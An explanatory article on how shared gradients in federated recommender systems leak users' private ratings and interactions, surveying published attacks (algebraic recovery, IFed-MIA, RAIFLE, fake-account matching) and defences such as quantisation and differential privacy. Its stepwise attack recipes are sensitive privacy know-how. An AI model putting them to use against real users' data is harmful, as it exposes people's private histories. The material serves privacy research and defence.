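# Gradient leakage from shared model updates in federated learning, and low-bit quantisation as a defence

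## How a recommender is trained without pooling users' data

A recommender system predicts which films, books or products a person will like from records, called interactions, of what that person and many others have rated, clicked or bought. Usually one company collects all the interactions on its own servers and trains a model there. In federated learning, many participants instead train one model together, and each keeps its data and sends out only model updates. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google (2016) coined the name in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, with phones in mind as the participants, and federated recommenders followed in 2019.

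A model update is usually a gradient, a list of numbers giving the change to each model parameter that would reduce the error on a participant's data. Gradients can leak which items a person rated. One proposed remedy is ternary quantisation, which randomly replaces every number in the gradient with one of three values before upload. *Vertical Federated Graph Neural Network for Recommender System* (Mai and Pang, 2023) introduces VerFedGNN, a recommender that uses this method.

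### Matrix factorisation

The most common model in federated recommenders, according to Sun, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Federated Recommendation Systems*, is matrix factorisation. Picture the ratings as a table with a row for each user and a column for each item. Nearly all of its cells are empty, because nobody rates more than a sliver of a catalogue. Matrix factorisation gives user u a short vector of learned numbers, p_u, and item i a vector of the same length, q_i. It fills an empty cell with their inner product:

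ŷ_ui = p_u · q_i

Such a vector is called an embedding. Nobody decides in advance what its numbers mean, because training only adjusts them so that the predictions better match the ratings people gave. In a film recommender, the number in one position might end up measuring how much of a comedy the film is in a film's vector, and how much the user likes comedies in a user's vector.

The mismatch is a squared error. Write y_ui for the real rating and e_ui = y_ui − p_u · q_i for the amount by which the prediction misses it. Training minimises the sum of e_ui² over all the rated pairs, plus a small penalty that stops the vectors from growing large. Leaving the penalty aside, one rating contributes these two gradients:

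gradient for q_i = −2 e_ui p_u

gradient for p_u = −2 e_ui q_i

*Secure Federated Matrix Factorization* (Chai, Wang and colleagues, 2019) uses this form; some papers halve the loss, which removes the factor of 2. For example, if a user has the vector (1, 2) and a film has (1.5, 1), the predicted rating is 3.5. If the user gave the film 5, the error is 1.5 and the gradient for the film's vector is −2 × 1.5 × (1, 2) = (−3, −6). Training multiplies this gradient by a small number, the learning rate, and subtracts the result from the film's vector. With a learning rate of 0.05, the film's vector becomes (1.65, 1.3) and the predicted rating rises to 4.25. The film's gradient is the user's private vector multiplied by a single number, which is a large part of why it leaks.

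### One federated round

In the simplest federated version each phone is one participant. The server holds the item vectors, while the phone holds its owner's ratings and the vector p_u. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Practical and Secure Federated Recommendation with Personalized Mask*, set out a round like this:

1. The phone downloads the current item vectors from the server.
2. It updates the user's vector with the ratings stored on the phone.
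3. For each item the user rated, it computes the gradient of that item's vector.
4. It uploads those gradients.
5. The server adds up the gradients that have arrived for each item and moves the item's vector accordingly.

The next round starts from the new item vectors, and the rounds repeat until the vectors barely change. The ratings and p_u never leave the phone. In Chai and colleagues' version, the phone computes both gradients from the vectors at the start of the round, so the phone in the example above would upload (−3, −6), scaled by the learning rate, as its update for that film.

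Step 5 takes a plain sum. The general recipe of McMahan and colleagues is a weighted average:

w_new = w − η Σ_k (n_k / n) g_k

Here w stands for all the shared parameters, η for the learning rate, g_k for participant k's average gradient, n_k for the number of training examples participant k holds, and n for the total. A participant with 30 ratings therefore counts three times as much as one with 10. Only a random fraction of participants takes part in each round.

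Participants can also take several training steps on their own data and upload the updated parameters instead of a gradient. McMahan and colleagues named this federated averaging, and it cut the number of rounds their models needed by a factor of 10 to 100. The uploaded parameters still reveal information about the gradients. After a single local step, the server operator can subtract the old parameters from the new ones, divide by the learning rate, and recover the gradient up to its sign. After several steps, the same calculation gives the sum of several gradients, which is harder to interpret but still comes from one participant's data.

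McMahan and colleagues wanted fewer training rounds because bandwidth was limited. They expected phones to upload at 1 megabyte per second or less and to join only a few rounds a day. Updates with fewer bits per number are attractive because they reduce the amount of data to upload, regardless of their effect on privacy.

### Horizontal and vertical settings

*Federated Machine Learning* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2019) gives examples of two ways data can be divided among participants. In the horizontal setting, two regional banks record the same facts about different customers. In the vertical setting, a bank and an online shop in the same city have mostly the same customers but record different things about them.

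In a recommender, items take the place of the recorded facts, so horizontal participants hold different users and the same items. Each participant can be a single phone, and there can be millions of them. *A Scenario-Oriented Survey of Federated Recommender Systems* (Mi, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes how the model is typically divided. The user's vector stays private on the device, and the item vectors are shared. The function that predicts a rating from a user vector and an item vector is also shared if it has its own parameters.

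Vertical participants are organisations that share the same users but offer different items. *Federated Learning Meets Natural Language Processing* (2021) gives the example of a film service and a book service with many customers in common. In this setting, the user and item vectors swap roles. In VerFedGNN, each organisation keeps its item embeddings private, and the server holds the rest, including the user embeddings, which all the organisations download and help to improve. Before training, the organisations run private set intersection, a cryptographic protocol that finds the users they have in common without disclosing the rest of their customer lists.

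A phone sends gradients for the items one person rated, whereas an organisation sends a table with a row for every shared user. The information to protect also differs. The film service already knows what its customers watched there, but it should not learn which books they bought from the other company.

The terminology is not settled. Gao, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *Privacy Threats Against Federated Matrix Factorization*, reserve "horizontal" for participants whose ratings cover the same users and the same items. They call both of the settings above "federated transfer" because, they argue, privacy attacks during training are the same in each. The algebra of matrix factorisation supports this, since p and q enter the prediction symmetrically and exchanging users for items turns one setting into the other. The victim is more exposed in the vertical setting, though, because the organisations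 have matched their user lists and an attacker can link an inferred purchase to an identifiable customer. When two companies with different customers train together, a curious company can at most attach a rating to an unnamed user of the other.

### Recommenders built on graphs

VerFedGNN replaces the separately learned user vector of matrix factorisation with one that a graph neural network builds from the user's items. The graph has a node for every user and every item, and a line joins each user to the items they rated. Every node starts with an embedding. To build a user's vector, the network takes a weighted sum of the embeddings of the items the user rated, adds the user's own embedding, multiplies the result by a learned matrix and applies a simple nonlinear function. In the graph convolutional variant, an item's weight is 1/√(N_u N_v), where N_u is the number of items the user rated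 and N_v is the number of users who rated the item, so a widely rated film counts for less than an obscure one. The network builds each item's vector from the embeddings of its users in the same way. A second layer repeats the operation on the new vectors, so the user's vector also reflects other people who rated the same items. The final vector is a weighted sum of the vectors from each layer, and the predicted rating is again the inner product of the user and item vectors.

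That sum over items is harder to compute in federated training because no participant holds the whole graph. *FedGNN* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2021) addresses the horizontal setting. Each phone builds its user's vector from the user's own ratings and the embeddings of neighbouring users who rated some of the same items, then uploads gradients for the network's weights and for the embeddings. In VerFedGNN, each organisation computes the part of the sum that concerns its own items and sends a compressed version to the other organisations. It separately uploads gradients of the shared parameters to the server, and ternary quantisation protects only these gradients.

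### Who might be watching

Researchers usually assume an honest-but-curious attacker, which follows the protocol but tries to learn from every message it receives. In their 2019 overview, Yang and colleagues write that horizontal systems typically guard against a curious server and trust the participants, while vertical systems guard against the participants. Mai and Pang guard against both the server and the participants.

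The server's operator sees the most, because it receives each participant's upload separately in every round and knows the shared parameters that the participant started from. McMahan and colleagues acknowledged that federated learning still requires some trust in the server. They added that averaging doesn't require the sender's identity, so participants could upload through an anonymising network such as Tor. That might help when millions of phones take part, but it would do little when the only participants are three companies.

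A fellow participant normally sees only the shared model before and after each round, but that can be enough to work out another participant's update. Gao and colleagues showed that with two participants and plain averaging, one can subtract its own contribution to get the other's. Suppose a shared parameter starts at 1.0, participant A's training moves its copy to 1.2, and the average comes back as 1.05. Then B's copy must have been 0.9, and with a learning rate of 0.1, B's gradient was 1. With a hundred participants, the same subtraction gives only the sum of the other 99 contributions. Some designs drop the server and have participants send updates straight to one another. The neighbours who receive an update then see what the server would have seen, although Sun and colleagues count this design as avoiding the privacy problem of a central server.

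A participant can also learn more by planting adversarial users, which are fake accounts whose ratings it chose and therefore knows. Mai and Pang's attacker is a company that opens such accounts on another company's platform. This stretches the word "honest" somewhat, because the company sends every message the protocol requires but has tampered with the underlying data.

An eavesdropper who taps a user's link to the server sees the same upload the server receives, unless it is encrypted in transit. Chai and colleagues send uploads over TLS, the protocol that secures ordinary web traffic, which prevents the eavesdropper from reading them. TLS does not hide the uploads from the server, because the encrypted channel ends there.

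### Differential privacy

To hide something from the server, a participant has to alter the message before sending it, and then it needs some measure of how much the altered message still gives away. The standard one is differential privacy. Let M be a randomised procedure that takes a private input and produces a message. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbouring inputs x and x′ and every set S of possible messages,

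P(M(x) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(x′) ∈ S) + δ

Swapping the private input for a neighbouring one can raise the probability of any outcome to at most e^ε times its original value, plus δ. If ε and δ are both zero, neighbouring inputs produce messages with exactly the same distribution, so nobody can tell from the message which input produced it. Smaller values give stronger privacy.

Whoever writes the definition chooses what counts as neighbouring. Two versions of a database are commonly neighbouring if they differ in one person's record. Mai and Pang treat two lists of numbers as neighbouring if their entries differ by at most 1 in total. The value of a guarantee depends on this choice as much as on ε and δ.

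In the original, central form of differential privacy, a trusted party collects the raw data and randomises only what it publishes. Local differential privacy requires each message to meet the privacy condition before it leaves the participant, so nobody has to trust the collector. Mai and Pang require this local form for the gradients in VerFedGNN.

In 1965, before the idea had its current name, Stanley Warner proposed randomised response as a way to ask embarrassing questions in surveys. In a common version, you are asked, for example, whether you watched a certain film, and you toss a coin in private. On heads you answer truthfully. On tails you toss again and say "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. Someone who watched the film says "yes" with probability 3/4, and someone who did not does so with probability 1/4. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, and the same holds for "no" with the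 roles reversed, so the procedure satisfies the definition with ε = ln 3, about 1.1, and δ = 0.

Anyone who answered "yes" can plausibly deny having watched the film, but the total still shows roughly how many people did. If a fraction t of the people watched it, the expected share of "yes" answers is 1/4 + t/2, so 400 "yes" answers out of 1,000 give an estimate of 30% for t. The noise averages out over many people, and training with quantised gradients relies on the same averaging.

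The coin procedure also satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/2, because 3/4 = 1/4 + 1/2. Mai and Pang state their guarantee for ternary quantisation in this form, with ε = 0 and δ alone accounting for the leakage.

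## What one user's gradient reveals about the items rated

The gradient that a phone uploads for an item, −2e p, follows from the chain rule. For one rating the loss is e² = (y − p·q)², where p is the user's vector and q the item's. Raising the k-th number in q by a small amount lowers e by p_k times that amount, so

∂(e²)/∂q_k = 2e × (−p_k) = −2e p_k

Suppose a user with vector p = (0.5, 1) watched film A, which has vector q = (0.4, 0.2). The system records the viewing as y = 1. The model predicts 0.5 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.2 = 0.4, so the error is 0.6 and the gradient is −1.2 × (0.5, 1) = (−0.6, −1.2).

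In practice, the penalty that keeps the vectors short adds a multiple of q to this gradient. The server can subtract this term because it has both q, which it sent to the phone, and the size of the penalty.

### Zero rows and a common direction

An item that the phone did not train on does not affect its loss, so the gradient for that item is zero. If the phone uploads a table with a row for every item in the catalogue, the server can list the items it trained on, because they correspond to the non-zero rows. If the phone saves bandwidth by sending only those rows, it has to label them with item numbers, which give the server the same list. Anyone who can read the upload can read the list, without any calculation or knowledge of the model. The list can be sensitive even without the ratings. *Membership Inference Attacks on Recommender Systems* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example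 of a health recommender, where a link between a person and a medical item could expose that person's treatment.

The non-zero rows are also all multiples of the same vector p. Say the user also watched film B, with the vector (1, 0.3). The prediction is 0.8, the error is 0.2 and the gradient is (−0.2, −0.4). The server receives (−0.6, −1.2) for film A and (−0.2, −0.4) for film B. In both rows the second number is twice the first, so p must be a multiple of (1, 2).

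That is already enough to work out the user's taste, because the server holds every item vector and can rank the whole catalogue by inner product with (1, 2). The unknown multiple scales every prediction equally, so it doesn't change their order unless it is negative. A negative multiple would reverse the ranking, but the server could probably detect this, because the films the user chose to watch would tend to come out at the bottom.

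The lengths of the rows also leak information about the ratings. Film A's row is three times as long as film B's because the model's error on it was three times as large. Mi and colleagues warn that the size of an update can expose whether a rating was high or low. The effect should be strongest at the start of training. If the vectors start close to zero, the predictions do too, and each error roughly equals the rating, so a five-star film gets a row about five times as long as a one-star film.

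### Recovering the ratings from two rounds

After one upload, the only number the server lacks is the scale s in p = s × (1, 2). It can calculate the ratings for any guess at s. For film A, the error would be 0.3/s and the predicted rating 0.8s, so the real rating would be 0.3/s + 0.8s. Guessing s = 1 gives ratings of 1.1 and 1.7 for the two films, and s = 0.25 gives 1.4 and 0.8. The true value, s = 0.5, gives exactly 1 for both. If the server is programmed to accept only whole-number ratings, it can therefore rule out most guesses from a single round.

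With two uploads from the same phone it doesn't need to guess. Chai and colleagues proved this in 2019, and Yang and colleagues restated the argument in three equations in their 2021 paper on personalised masks. Without the penalty terms, and with a prime marking the later round, the equations are:

g_i = −2 (y_i − p·q_i) p

g_i′ = −2 (y_i − p′·q_i′) p′

p′ = p + 2η Σ_j (y_j − p·q_j) q_j

The server has both gradients, g_i and g_i′, and both versions of the item vectors, which it sent out. It normally sets the learning rate η too. The sum runs over the items the phone trained on, which the server can identify from the non-zero rows of the gradient. Only p, p′ and the ratings are unknown.

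Chai and colleagues eliminate the unknowns one at a time. The server uses the ratios within a gradient row to write every entry of p in terms of one of them. It then replaces each error in the third equation with a gradient entry divided by an entry of p, which gives p′ in terms of that one entry too. The user's rating of a film is the same in both rounds, so the server can set the two expressions for it equal. This leaves one equation with one unknown, which the server can solve with a standard numerical method such as Newton's. It then finds the ratings by substitution.

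In the example, a second upload helps to determine s. With a learning rate of 0.1, training on films A and B moves the user's vector from (0.5, 1) to (0.588, 1.036). The second number in each row is therefore 1.76 times the first in the next upload, down from exactly twice. The size of this drop depends on s. The ratio would have fallen to 1.93 if s were 1, and to 1.34 if s were 0.25. Only s = 0.5 and s = −0.5 give 1.76, and s = −0.5 would make both ratings −1.

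The server can use the phone's next upload even if it comes several rounds later, because the user's vector changes only when that phone takes part. The attack requires access to the phone's separate uploads, which secure aggregation would prevent. It also requires knowing exactly how the phone updates p. The equations above assume a single plain gradient step per round, and they fail if the phone makes many passes over its data before uploading.

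Chai and colleagues derived the attack but did not try it on data. *PrivMVMF* (Mai and Pang, 2022), which came before VerFedGNN, tried it on MovieLens-1M, a public dataset in which 6,040 users gave about 915,000 ratings to 3,952 films. Its model also predicts each user's age group, gender, occupation and region from the vector p, so the phone uploads gradients for those as well. When the phones took ordinary gradient steps and sent rows only for rated films, the server recovered 82% of the ratings exactly from two rounds, along with 92% of the personal attributes.

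In another version, the phone calculates the best p for its ratings and attributes each round, given the current shared vectors, instead of improving p gradually. This makes the attack easier. The formula for p is public, so the server can write p in terms of the ratings and attributes and solve for them after one round. It recovered 99% of the ratings. Small amounts of random noise did not stop the attack, but at a noise scale of 2 its accuracy on ratings was close to guessing.

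Mai and Pang also had the phones send gradients for every film, treating an unrated film as a rating of zero with a low weight. The server's accuracy was then 88% from one round and 82% from two, and noise reduced it much less than when the phones sent gradients for rated films alone. These figures are harder to interpret because the average user had rated only about 151 of the 3,952 films. If the score covers all the films, as the paper's notation implies, an attacker who always answered "unrated" would be right 96% of the time. The figures for rated films alone are better evidence that the attack works.

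### Unrated items as negative examples

Most services record clicks, views or purchases and have few star ratings. Every interaction is then a 1, and a model trained only on 1s could fit the data perfectly by predicting 1 for everything. To prevent this, each phone usually picks some items its owner has not interacted with and trains on them with y = 0. These are called negative examples, and a common ratio is four for every real interaction.

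Negative examples also have non-zero gradients, so the list of non-zero rows now mixes items the user interacted with and randomly sampled ones. An item on the list has a one in five chance of being real. This gives the user some protection, but the list is still informative. In a commonly used version of Steam-200K, a public record of who played which video games, the average user has played 31 of 5,134 games. Before the upload, the server could estimate a 0.6% chance that such a user had played a random game. If the game appears on the list, the chance is 20%.

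The protection also wears off if the phone draws new negative examples each round, because the real interactions appear every time and the random ones mostly don't. A Steam user with 31 games would train on 124 negative examples out of about 5,100 unplayed games. On average, only three unplayed games would appear in both of two rounds, along with all 31 real ones. MovieLens-100K, a set of film ratings, has fewer items and more interactions per user, so the overlap takes longer to disappear, but only about two unrated films would appear in all five of five rounds, along with 106 rated ones. A phone can avoid this by keeping the same negative examples throughout. Fake items that a phone adds purely as a disguise have a similar weakness.

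In plain matrix factorisation, one round can be enough for the server to tell real interactions from negative examples. Suppose the user from the earlier example trains on film C as a negative example, and C has the vector (0.2, 0.2). The prediction is 0.3 and the true value is 0, so the error is −0.3 and the gradient is (0.3, 0.6). This gradient lies on the same line as those for A and B but points the opposite way. Whenever the predictions lie between 0 and 1, the error is positive for real interactions and negative for negative examples, so the server can sort the rows into two groups by direction. The group with about a fifth of the rows contains the real interactions.

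Many recommenders replace the inner product with a neural network and let the phone train for several passes before it uploads. The rows then no longer lie on one line, so the server needs another way to separate them. *Interaction-level Membership Inference Attack Against Federated Recommender Systems* (Yuan, Yang and colleagues, 2023) presents one for an honest-but-curious server. Membership inference means deciding whether a given record was in the training data, and here the record is one user's interaction with one item. The paper calls the attack IMIA, but the survey by He and colleagues calls it IFed-MIA.

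The attack assumes that two models which start from the same item vectors and train on nearly the same data end up with similar item vectors, even if their user vectors started out different. If one item's label is wrong, that item's vector ends up further from its counterpart in the other model. Yuan and colleagues first tested this in an easy case, where the attacker knows all but one of a user's labels. Comparing distances gave the correct missing label for 94% to nearly 100% of users with one type of recommender and 80% to 91% with another.

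A real attacker knows none of the labels, so the server starts from random ones and improves them:

1. It lists the items whose vectors the phone changed.
2. It labels a fifth of them 1 at random and the rest 0.
3. It trains its own copy of the model on these labels, with a made-up user vector.
4. It measures how far each item vector in its copy is from the one the phone uploaded.
5. It accepts the labels of the closest 20% of items as correct, and fixes them.
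6. It assigns new random labels to the other items and repeats the process until it has found enough real interactions.

Random labels are a fairly accurate starting point. With four negative examples for every real interaction, labels assigned at random in the same ratio are 68% correct on average.

To carry out the attack, the server needs the phone's individual upload, the learning rate and the ratio of negative examples. It normally sets the last two itself. The server sends no false messages and can run the attack later from stored uploads, so the user cannot notice it.

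Yuan and colleagues tested the attack on two recommenders, using data from MovieLens-100K (943 users), Steam-200K (3,753 users) and Amazon purchases of mobile phones and accessories (13,174 users). One recommender, Fed-NCF, feeds the user and item vectors through a small neural network. The other, Fed-LightGCN, first mixes the user's vector with those of the items in the user's own graph. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of the attacker's picks that were right with the share of real interactions the attacker found. The attacker picks about as many items as there are real interactions, so an F1 of 0.59 means roughly 59% of its picks were right.

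| Recommender | Dataset | Random guessing | Clustering the item vectors | IFed-MIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fed-NCF | MovieLens-100K | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.59 |
| Fed-NCF | Steam-200K | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| Fed-NCF | Amazon | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| Fed-LightGCN | MovieLens-100K | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.39 |
| Fed-LightGCN | Steam-200K | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.60 |
| Fed-LightGCN | Amazon | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.43 |

The server can improve on these scores by accepting only the closest 10% of labels in each repetition, which raised its F1 on MovieLens with Fed-NCF to nearly 0.8 but required more computation. Knowing which items are most popular also helped the server in most cases. Users with few interactions were more exposed than heavy users. Yuan and colleagues think Fed-LightGCN leaks less because more of what it learns is held in its private user vectors and less in the shared item vectors.

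Their defence, based on this explanation, adds a penalty to the phone's loss for moving the item vectors far from the versions it downloaded, which pushes the learning into the private vector. On MovieLens with Fed-NCF, this cut the attack's F1 to 0.21, the level of guessing. The model's hit rate fell only from 37% to 35%. Hit rate is how often the top ten recommendations included a film that the user had watched but the phone had left out of training.

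Adding random noise to the uploaded vectors did worse in the same test. Enough noise to lower the F1 to 0.25 also lowered the hit rate to 17%. But for Fed-LightGCN on Steam, a moderate amount of noise lowered the F1 from 0.60 to 0.34 and the hit rate by less than one percentage point. The results are therefore more mixed than Yuan and colleagues' conclusion that noise works only with a large loss of accuracy.

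### Searching for the interactions that fit the upload

IFed-MIA draws labels at random and keeps the ones that seem to fit. Gradient inversion searches more systematically. The attacker simulates the phone's training on guessed data, measures the distance between the simulated update and the real one, and adjusts the guess to shrink that distance. Researchers developed the method mainly to reconstruct images and text.

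Pham, Kulkarni and Houmansadr, in *RAIFLE*, which they presented at the NDSS security symposium in February 2025, adapted it to clicks and other interactions. A click is either 0 or 1, and a search that moves in small steps cannot use values that only jump. RAIFLE therefore lets each guess take any value in between, so that an item can be, say, 0.7 clicked during the search. With θ̂ for the parameters the user uploads, X for the items, θ for the shared model and g for the phone's training procedure, the server looks for the interactions I′ that minimise

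‖θ̂ − g(X, θ, I′)‖²

If the simulated update changes linearly with I′, the search cannot get stuck in a false minimum. If the items' effects on the update are also linearly independent, there is only one solution. The gradient −2(y − p·q)p changes linearly with y when p is known. In a federated recommender, however, p stays on the phone, so the server searches for p and the interactions together, and these guarantees no longer apply.

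RAIFLE still worked very well when Pham and colleagues tested it on a neural recommender of the same type and size as Yuan and colleagues' Fed-NCF, again with four negative examples per interaction. They measured success by AUC, the probability that the attack gives a randomly chosen real interaction a higher score than a randomly chosen negative example. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1. RAIFLE averaged 0.998 on MovieLens-100K and 0.960 on Steam-200K. Its F1 scores were 0.98 and 0.92, compared with the 0.59 and 0.67 that Yuan and colleagues reported.

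The comparison on Steam is loose, because Pham and colleagues used a version of the dataset with 12,393 users and about 10 interactions each, while Yuan and colleagues had fewer users with 31 interactions each. Pham and colleagues also gave the model new random parameters before each user trained it, so their results describe the first round of training and may not apply to a model that is nearly finished. The gap on MovieLens is still large enough to suggest that IFed-MIA badly understated the leak. Against the penalty defence, RAIFLE's F1 was 0.38 on MovieLens and 0.32 on Steam, so the defence still removes most of the leak, but the attacker now does better than guessing.

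RAIFLE is best known for an attack in which the server tampers with the items it shows to users, but this recommender test involved no tampering. Each item has its own row in the recommender's upload, and the rows alone were enough. Tampering matters in learning to rank, where a search engine learns from clicks how to order its results. In that setting, the phone trains only a shared scoring function, whose inputs are features of each document, such as how often the search terms occur in it. The upload has no separate row for each document, so the effects of all the clicks blend together.

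To separate the documents' contributions to a user's update, the server replaces their features with random noise before sending them out, so that each document leaves a distinct trace. Pham and colleagues tested this on MSLR-WEB10K, a Microsoft dataset with 136 features per document, with each simulated user training a linear scoring function on 48 searches. Ordinary gradient inversion did no better than guessing, while replacing the features with noise raised the AUC to between 0.80 and 0.86, depending on how the users clicked. When the scoring function was a small neural network, the AUC with noise was between 0.91 and 0.96.

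The tampering server is a stronger attacker than the honest-but-curious one. It has to control the features that phones train on, and most of them on MSLR-WEB10K, where replacing only half gave results close to guessing. When phones extract the features themselves from pictures, the server can still influence them by altering the pictures slightly, but the gain was smaller, and in a few settings there was none. Training on noise also harms the shared model. The server can limit the damage by discarding the updates of the users it attacks, or by attacking only a few users at a time.

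Local differential privacy noise weakened RAIFLE. On the MovieLens recommender, the attack's AUC fell from 1.00 to 0.74 at ε = 500 and to 0.56 at ε = 100. On Steam, it was still 0.90 and 0.72 at those settings. Both values of ε are so large that the formal guarantee is almost meaningless, but system builders use these noise levels because stronger noise harms accuracy too much. At ε = 1, the attack failed completely on both datasets.

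Most gradient inversion attacks assume that the attacker knows every parameter of the model. Deng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Twice the Gradient, Twice the Privacy Risk in Federated Learning?*, found that reconstruction becomes inaccurate when user embeddings stay private, because too many combinations of data and user embedding fit a single gradient. Their method, MGradInv, requires the reconstructed data to fit gradients from several training steps at once, which reduced the errors and kept the search from settling on wrong answers. Chai and colleagues derived the same remedy with algebra, and MGradInv lets a computer apply it to more complicated models. The attacker needs the shared parameters and more than one gradient from the same user, but does not have to tamper with anything.

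The gradients can be as many as 230 training steps apart, which matters because a server may wait a long time before it receives another update from the same phone. The attack worked best on uploads from early in training and got worse as the model converged, probably because every gradient has the error e as a factor and the errors shrink as the model improves.

Deng and colleagues' finding that one gradient is not enough seems to conflict with RAIFLE's near-perfect scores from one upload. The difference may arise because RAIFLE's attacker only had to choose between 0 and 1 for each item. In the example with films A and B, an attacker who knows that both ratings are 1 can find the scale s from a single round, but one who has to consider every possible rating is left with a range of solutions.

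Some recent tests have been more reassuring, but the one in *FedCRF* (2026), which describes a recommender that works across several domains, used a limited attack. The attacker only compares the finished item embeddings that participants upload, assuming that items with similar embeddings have users in common. Its F1 scores were very low on every dataset. However, it doesn't simulate the participant's training, which is what makes IFed-MIA and RAIFLE effective, so the low scores are weak evidence about what a capable server could learn from the same uploads.

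### What changes when the participant is a company

In the vertical setting an organisation uploads gradients for user embeddings, and with plain matrix factorisation the row for user u is

−2 Σ_i e_ui q_i

where the sum runs over that organisation's items that u rated. A non-zero row shows that this person is an active customer of the company, but it doesn't directly show what they bought. The item vectors are private, and the row adds several of them together, so the server cannot read off a common direction as it can with a phone's upload. If the company trains without negative examples, a customer with a single purchase is an exception, because the row is then a multiple of one item's vector. The attacker still has to find out which item that is, for example by comparing the row with that of a user whose purchases it knows.

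Rounding the gradients before upload does not necessarily hide who is active. A quantiser that always maps zero to zero leaves all-zero rows unchanged, which limits what its privacy guarantee can cover.

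## How similar updates let an attacker match one user to another

When a bookshop and a film service train together, the bookshop uploads a gradient row for each shared customer. A single rating contributes −2 e_ui q_i to that row, so over all the books that customer u rated,

gradient for p_u = −2 Σ_i e_ui q_i

The row is therefore a weighted sum of the vectors of the rated books, and each weight depends on the model's error on that rating. Two customers who rated the same books have similar rows if the model's errors on their ratings are also similar. This is most likely early in training, when each error roughly equals the rating, so two customers who gave the same books the same ratings have almost identical rows.

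The sum is more complicated in VerFedGNN. The items' final vectors replace q_i, and the network's weights transform the result. A user's embedding also feeds into the vectors of the items they rated, and through them into the predictions for other people, so those people's errors also enter the gradient. Mai and Pang still expect users with the same items to have similar gradients, and warn that a company could learn a customer's history by comparing the customer's gradients with those of adversarial users.

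### Searching for a matching set of fake users

Suppose the film service wants to know which books one of its customers has rated at the bookshop. The attack goes as follows:

1. The film service opens fake accounts at the bookshop and has each one rate a single book. It adds the same accounts to its own customer list, so that private set intersection counts them as shared users.
2. After a training round, it records the gradient row of each fake account.
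3. It searches for the set of fake accounts whose rows add up to something as close as possible to the victim's row.
4. It concludes that the victim rated the books those accounts rated.

To match users, the film service needs the bookshop's own gradients. It has them if it runs the server or cooperates with whoever does. If there are only two companies and the server simply adds their gradients, the film service can also recover the bookshop's gradients by subtracting its own contribution from the change in the shared embeddings.

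Take three books, A, B and C, and fake accounts whose gradients are A = (−1, 0), B = (0, −1) and C = (1, −0.5). The victim's gradient is (−1, −1). Cosine similarity measures how nearly two vectors point the same way: it is their inner product divided by the product of their lengths, and it runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction. For account A alone it is 1 / (1 × √2), or 0.71. The film service calculates it for every possible set:

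| Fake accounts | Sum of gradients | Cosine similarity to the victim |
|---|---|---|
| A | (−1, 0) | 0.71 |
| B | (0, −1) | 0.71 |
| C | (1, −0.5) | −0.32 |
| A + B | (−1, −1) | 1.00 |
| A + C | (0, −0.5) | 0.71 |
| B + C | (1, −1.5) | 0.20 |
| A + B + C | (0, −1.5) | 0.71 |

Only A + B matches, so the film service infers that the victim rated books A and B and not C.

The example works because the model's errors on the victim's ratings are the same size as its errors on the fake accounts' ratings. If its error on the victim's rating of A were three times as large, the victim's row would be (−3, −1). The cosine similarity would then be 0.95 for A alone and 0.89 for A + B, so the attacker would miss book B. Using ordinary distance, the attacker would correctly pick A + B in this case, but would be wrong in others. If the model's errors on both of the victim's ratings were a fifth as large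 as those on the fake accounts' ratings, the victim's row would be (−0.2, −0.2). Its direction would still match A + B exactly, but the nearest sum would be A + C. If the model instead overestimates the victim's rating of B, that book's contribution points the opposite way, and adding B's fake account makes the match worse.

An attacker could open several accounts per book and rate the book differently from each, but the search would take longer. The attacker might also let the weights vary freely, but then the solution is no longer unique. In the example, 1.5 times B minus C also gives exactly (−1, −1). Mai and Pang used embeddings of six numbers, so with free weights an attacker could reproduce any victim's gradient exactly from any six books whose gradients are linearly independent.

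The number of possible sets is a further obstacle. Three books can form seven sets, and twenty can form more than a million. With 1,000 books there are about 167 million sets of three or fewer, and with only six numbers to compare, many wrong sets will nearly match by chance. Mai and Pang prove that a closely related search, for the items behind a sum of embeddings, is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. This protects heavy readers more than light ones, because the proof concerns the hardest cases. For a customer who rated two books out of 1,000, the attacker has to check about 500,000 pairs, which is easy for a computer. In Mai and Pang's trial on MovieLens-1M, subset matching recovered few interactions even from gradients without quantisation.

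### Matching item embeddings directly

The search becomes trivial if the companies exchange the embeddings of individual items. Mai and Pang showed this on FedPerGNN, a 2022 graph recommender from the group that developed FedGNN. FedPerGNN was designed for phones, which receive the embeddings of anonymous neighbouring users. Mai and Pang adapted it to the vertical setting, so that the film service receives the embeddings of the books each shared customer rated, but not the titles.

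Fake accounts supply the titles. An account that rated only book j brings back a single embedding, which must belong to book j. The film service labels it and repeats this for other books. For each unlabelled embedding q in a real customer's list, it then picks

ĵ = the labelled book j with the smallest ‖q_j − q‖₁

where the double bars stand for the sum of the absolute differences between the two vectors. Nothing has blurred the embeddings, so the distance is zero whenever the film service has labelled the right book.

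Mai and Pang ran the attack on MovieLens-1M, with films divided among the participants. They compared FedPerGNN with VerFedGNN and with FedSage+, in which participants train a generator to produce plausible embeddings for neighbours they cannot see. Precision is the share of the attacker's answers that were right, and recall is the share of real interactions the attacker found.

| Films covered by fake users | FedPerGNN: precision, recall | FedSage+: precision, recall | VerFedGNN: precision, recall |
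|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.00, 0.21 | 0.14, 0.03 | 0.01, 0.01 |
| 50% | 1.00, 0.49 | 0.22, 0.08 | 0.02, 0.01 |
| 80% | 1.00, 0.81 | 0.26, 0.10 | 0.02, 0.01 |

Against FedPerGNN, the attacker found every interaction with a film it had labelled, so its recall depended only on how much its labels covered. Its precision was also perfect, which suggests that it accepted only exact matches, since the nearest label to an unlabelled film is always wrong.

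With one account per film, an attacker needs about 3,160 accounts to cover 80% of MovieLens-1M, compared with 6,040 real users. Twelve accounts would be enough for all 3,952 films if the attacker numbered the films in binary and had the k-th account rate every film whose k-th digit is 1. The accounts in which an embedding appears would then identify the film's number. Each account would have to rate about half the catalogue, which might attract attention.

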